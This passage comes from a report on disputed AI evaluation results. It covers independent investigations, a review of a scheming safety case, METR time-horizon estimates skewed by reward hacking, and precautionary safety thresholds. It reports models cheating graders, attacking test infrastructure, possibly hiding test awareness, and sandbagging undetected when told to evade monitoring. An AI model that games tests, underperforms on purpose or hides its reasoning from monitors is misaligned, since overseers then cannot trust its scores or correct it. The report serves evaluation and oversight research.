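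The investigators admit that their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction were affected by knowing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and suggested legislation if companies don't offer this voluntarily.

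The investigators needed OpenAI's knowledge of its own systems, which full independence would not have given them. They learned from the company that the real grader never checked how agents got their flags, and without that fact they could not have known that the whole effort was pointless. But their questions about missing data also led OpenAI to provide a much better set of transcripts.

Readers can weigh each claim by who could check it and whom it favours. OpenAI's finding that its own training had rewarded cheating is fairly credible even without outside confirmation, because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and instructions used in its products. That may well be true, but the result is preliminary and favours the company, so outsiders should test it before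 anyone relies on it.

Outside reviewers sometimes find little to dispute. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence about training in which graders accidentally took the models' written reasoning into account. The reviewer, who had discussed the analysis with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with it. Those discussions probably made the review better informed but less independent.

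### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Simplified, the argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness and an ability to act stealthily that matches the best humans.
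2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used a method called Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case independently, then broke it into claims, arguments and evidence and looked for "defeaters", doubts that could change the conclusion. They also worked out their own routes to severe harm and built counter-arguments.

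Several of the reviewers' concerns are about scope. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model. Finally, they wanted to know what would make the case expire, since developers are improving some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks.

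The reviewers' most important objection is to step 1, where Google DeepMind argues that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cite two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

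The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion limit, and both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a model could cause such harm deliberately without being caught. But the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary controls can let through one extremely damaging change. That puts the burden back on Google DeepMind to support step 1, for which the reviewers found little more than an analogy with human employees.

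Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the project and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. When they found no hazard analysis, they couldn't tell whether the company had done one without publishing it. Their criticism of the reasoning in step 1 doesn't depend on this, since anyone can check a public argument. Barrett and colleagues credit the company for making that possible and consider the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses.

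### Proposals for standing procedures

In all these cases, the outsiders either arranged special access with the developer or worked without it. METR has proposed independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would establish what the agents did and why, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower investigations could provide the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower investigations.

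*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits in which outside experts would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more access and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

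Several of their rules would help with disputes. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and auditors would disclose their financial relationships. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not unduly influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report even if the public version were redacted. Under these rules, OpenAI could still have kept its trade secrets out of the public Hugging Face report, but someone outside the company might have read the complete version.

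Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. This would discourage careless or deferential audits, but supervising auditors is different from deciding whether an auditor or a company has read a transcript correctly. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, so they have experience of auditing's problems and also stand to gain if auditing grows.

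Coordinated flaw disclosure comes closer to providing a judge. It adapts the software security practice of reporting a vulnerability privately so that the maker can fix it before the public learns of it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a version for AI in 2024, in which an independent panel adjudicates disputed reports. This would work best for flaws in released models, because the panel could reproduce the problem itself. In a case like the Hugging Face incident, the panel would need the developer's transcripts and training records, and its verdict would bind the developer only if the developer had agreed in advance or the law required it.

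## What an unresolved dispute does to the conclusion

Some disputes stay open because nobody has authority over both sides, and others because the evidence no longer exists. The evaluators still have to publish a score, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model. They can often do so without settling the dispute, provided they work out how much the score and the release decision depend on it.

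### The range that a dispute leaves open

Suppose a model makes n runs, of which s are clear successes and d are disputed. The success rate depends on how the team counts the disputed runs.

| Treatment of disputed runs | Success rate | With 100 runs, 40 clear successes and 20 disputed |
|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | s / n | 40% |
| All count as successes | (s + d) / n | 60% |
| The team drops them | s / (n − d) | 50% |

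The success rate in these 100 runs lies between 40% and 60%, whatever the right verdicts are. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the agreed assumptions narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that people can make sound decisions from such a range without first choosing between the competing accounts. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) applies the idea to AI evaluation logs that record only whether each answer was correct.

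The width of the range is d/n, the disputed share of the runs. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the equivalent result for missing outcomes and shows that narrowing the range requires further information or assumptions. Running the evaluation again won't narrow it if the same share of runs is disputed. With 100 runs, adding the 95% margin for chance to each end gives a range from about 31% to 69%. With 1,000 runs and 200 disputed, the range is still about 37% to 63%.

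Leaving chance aside, the dispute affects a decision only if the range includes the risk threshold. The model is above a 30% threshold and below a 70% threshold however the disputed runs are counted. If the threshold is 45%, the model crosses it when at least five of the 20 disputed runs are successes. Reviewers can then stop once they have confirmed five successes or rejected sixteen, even if they never agree about the rest.

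Dropping the disputed runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which in the example means ten successes out of 20. This assumption is often wrong because disputes cluster on hard tasks. Suppose 50 of the 100 runs were on short tasks, with 38 successes and no disputes. The other 50 were on long tasks, with two clear successes and all 20 disputed runs. Dropping the disputed runs cuts the long tasks' share of the data from 50% to 37.5%, so the overall score is 50% partly because the test has become easier. If the team gives short and long tasks equal weight again, the score falls to about 41%.

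Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions, and "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that rest on different ones. If a developer reports 40% and an evaluator reports 60% from the same transcripts, they would be close to dueling certitudes, and both could avoid this by publishing the range.

The same method works for missing results. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) describes an experiment with 720 agent runs, one of which ended without a valid score. The experiment's plan, written in advance, was to analyse the data twice in such cases, counting the missing run once as a success and once as a failure. The estimated effect differed by 1/240, or 0.42 percentage points, between the two analyses, so the missing run hardly mattered.

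*DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional design work, extends the method to scores with several weighted parts. The lower bound is the score with zero marks for the unobserved parts, and the upper bound is the score with full marks for them. If the observed parts carry 80% of the weight and the agent earned three-quarters of the marks on them, its score lies between 60% and 80%.

### A dispute that did not change the verdict

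METR published such a range when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It gave the model software tasks that take people a known time and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

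A monitor based on GPT-5 searched 385 runs for reward hacking and flagged 27. Staff read the flagged runs and upheld 14, a precision of 52%. The monitor had caught 95% of known hacks by other models at a similar false-positive threshold. If the tested model's hacks were as easy to spot, the monitor probably missed only about one.

METR counted the 14 runs as failures. They made up less than 4% of the total, but the estimated time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of its 95% interval fell from 10 hours to 6. Staff also read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks, some ambiguous and some requiring resources the agent didn't have. Excluding these tasks raised the estimate again.

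| Reward hacks count as | Tasks included | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | All | About 2h 42m | 1h 15m to 5h 50m |
| Successes | All | About 3h 48m | Up to 10h |
| Failures | Seven excluded | 3h 28m | Not given |
| Successes | Seven excluded | About 5h 15m | 2h to 17.4h |

The last row is deliberately generous, since METR considered all 14 hacks unambiguous. METR also calls the search for faulty tasks highly biased, because staff looked only at failures. However, excluding the seven tasks raised the estimate for the earlier model GPT-5 by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

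METR assessed whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or learn to acquire resources and survive without human help. From its standard estimate, it projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger. It judged the risk to be low on every count in the table.

That judgement is convincing for the model METR tested, because even the most generous estimate is far below 20 hours, but it is less convincing for the projection. If the projected worst case rises in proportion to the starting estimate, excluding the seven tasks would raise it to about 17 hours, and counting the hacks as successes as well would raise it to about 26. This scaling is crude, and METR never said that 26 hours would be dangerous, but the forecast has less room for error than the current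 score.

METR also had evidence that did not depend on the disputed runs. The model failed all ten attempts at two software projects that would each take a person more than 20 hours, though an earlier version of the model made six of those attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten failures would put its success rate below about 26%, but two projects can't represent all work of that length. Finally, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, including that OpenAI had not suppressed the model's capabilities or trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR states that it did not verify these assurances.

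### When no count is reliable

In June 2026, the same choices about cheating left METR without a usable score. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

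The curve explains why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, which gives a time horizon of eight hours. If counting disputed runs as successes raises the pass rate on eight-hour tasks to 70%, the curve becomes flatter and doesn't fall to 50% until about 210 hours. An increase of 20 percentage points on the longest tasks multiplies the time horizon by about 26, making it far longer than any task in the test.

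METR has few long tasks to constrain the curve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task normally gets six runs, and estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

When METR dropped the cheating attempts, several informative long tasks had no data left. This suggests Sol's cheating was concentrated on those tasks. If it had cheated in a random half of its runs, any given task would have lost all six of its runs only about 2% of the time. The dropped runs therefore probably didn't resemble the rest. The 71-hour estimate also depends on extending the curve from other, mostly shorter tasks.

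The disputed estimates also fall on both sides of a level that matters for risk. In 2025, METR had judged 20 hours to be safe, but two of the three estimates for Sol are well above that. METR still concluded from the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research (see the first section).

The trend makes the highest estimate, 270 hours, implausible. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier METR evaluation. At the faster of METR's two trends, in which the time horizon doubles every four months, going from 16 hours to 270 would take about 16 months, and reaching 71 hours would take about nine. But a particular model may not follow the trend, and one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it does.

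The benchmark scores are evidence about Sol itself. Cheating usually raises scores, so if a model cheats often and still gets ordinary scores, its real capabilities are probably not a huge advance. This reasoning fails if the benchmarks are so easy that leading models already score near the maximum, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Readers can't check either possibility, because OpenAI supplied the scores and METR does not list them in its summary.

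This evidence can probably support METR's conclusion, because fully automating AI research would take much more than an ordinary improvement. It couldn't support a finer claim, such as that Sol is weaker than Mythos Preview. METR's later *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* recommends gathering more direct evidence by analysing how much AI automation is speeding up progress inside a developer. Such an analysis would depend less on how evaluators score a few long tasks.

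The cheating also reassured METR that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies, since Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI reported it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questions this, citing a finding by Apollo Research, another AI safety group, that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware of them without saying so. Catching open misbehaviour is weak evidence that monitoring would catch anything a model conceals. METR acknowledges a version of this problem, saying it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less.

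### Acting as if the model had crossed the threshold

A developer doesn't always need a verdict before it acts. Under a precautionary rule, it applies the safeguards required at a risk threshold if it can't rule out that a model has reached that threshold. With a threshold of 55%, the model that scored between 40% and 60% would get the safeguards because the top of its range is above the threshold.

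The case for this rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of H if the model is dangerous. If the developer adds them needlessly, it loses C. If it omits them when they were needed, it is worse off by H − C than if it had added them. Under minimax regret, a decision rule that picks the option with the smaller worst-case loss, the developer should add the safeguards whenever H is more than twice C. The developer can apply minimax regret without knowing how likely the model is to be dangerous, which is useful when that is the point in dispute.

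Anthropic applied a precautionary rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy at the time set capability thresholds and matched them to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Anthropic had to move to a higher level if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. For Claude Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

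Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below this threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections and continued testing. The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about biological weapons, and limits on outgoing data that make the model harder to steal. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

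Anthropic had already planned to act early before it had these results. It wanted the protections ready before a model definitely required them, and it expected to improve them through use. The precautionary rule still required a firm finding that the model did not need the stricter protections of the next level, ASL-4.

OpenAI went through a similar process in 2026 but reached a definite finding. Under its framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter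 security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI spent the next few weeks gathering more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. The company was concerned that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

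The expert tests are the best of this evidence, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. OpenAI ran the assessment itself and had reasons both to want the finding and to avoid it. The finding delayed the company and restricted what it could sell, but it was also good publicity for the model's capabilities.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Those safeguards can also hinder ordinary users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

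### Vague tests and weak signals

One objection to the precautionary rule is that it rewards vague tests. A developer that never establishes whether a model has crossed a threshold can present its safeguards as voluntary caution, stay free to remove them, and avoid any duty that depends on a definite finding. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how reaching ASL-3 differs from being treated as if the model had reached it, and whether the difference meant Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra was also vague. It did not specify which of the two criteria was in question, as SiliconANGLE pointed out.

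Defenders of the rule can reply that it makes the developer bear the burden of its own uncertainty. A developer with a vague test has to add safeguards to models that a better test might have cleared, so it has a reason to improve the test. Without the rule, the developer would benefit even more from a vague test, because it could release the model with no extra safeguards.

This reply works only if the safeguards cost more than a better test and "not ruled out" carries all the duties of "crossed". If announcing a safety report or notifying a regulator depends on a definite finding, the developer still gains by not reaching one. A policy could remove this incentive by attaching the same duties to both classifications and setting a deadline for further tests.

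Another objection to precaution is that if a developer classifies every new model as possibly dangerous, outsiders learn little from the classification. Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem when it revised its policy in February. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", and the company's uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for wider action.

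Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

However, the tests produced the weak signal, not the precaution. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have had the same ambiguous results and no ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and says other companies adopted similar policies. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in less than four weeks, which suggests that a provisional classification can lead to a clear one. Cyber capability may be easier to settle because experts can watch a model break into a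 test system, whereas nobody can safely let novices try to make a weapon.

Precaution gets harder as safeguards become more expensive. Anthropic considers the cost of ASL-3 reasonable but says that some protections for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A precautionary rule that works when safeguards are cheap may therefore fail at the higher thresholds, where a mistake would do the most harm.

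Clearing a model may also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being told to, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

### What to disclose about disputed results

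Readers can judge a disputed result only if they can redo the count. An evaluation report should therefore give:

- the number of runs, and how many the team flagged, upheld, dismissed and left undecided
- the score and its interval under each reasonable counting rule
- the tasks affected, and how many runs each has left if the team drops the disputed ones
- the rule behind the main score, and whether the team chose it before seeing the results
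- each side's reasons, including any dissent, and who made the final decision
- whether any of the scores would change the risk classification
- the other evidence behind the conclusion, who supplied it and who checked it
- any relevant information that confidentiality terms kept out

METR's two reports include much of this list. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the flag counts and several alternative estimates, and labels OpenAI's assurances as unverified. The shorter report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives all three estimates, but not the number of cheating attempts or the benchmark scores that supported its conclusion.

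Sometimes a team has to change its rule after seeing the results, and *DRAFT-Bench* discloses such a change. Technical failures had removed three of Claude's cases from the original analysis, and the team later replaced each with the first new attempt under the same settings. One of those attempts failed. The agent succeeded on that case in a later diagnostic run, but the team kept the failure, which prevented it from retrying until the agent passed. The team also kept the original record.

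Claude succeeded in 16 of the 17 cases that had not needed replacing, and Astra succeeded in 14. The team discloses that the cause of Astra's failure is disputed in both of the cases that separate the models. If both disputes were resolved in Astra's favor, the models would tie, so a reader who saw only the totals would be too confident that Claude was better.

Teams should also date their corrections. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in tests that tempted it to, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of comparable tests. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how those tests related to the model's training. A clean result on a test that resembles the training tasks is weaker evidence about new situations. Anyone who relied on the original version can see from the dated change log that OpenAI has since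 added this context and a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".
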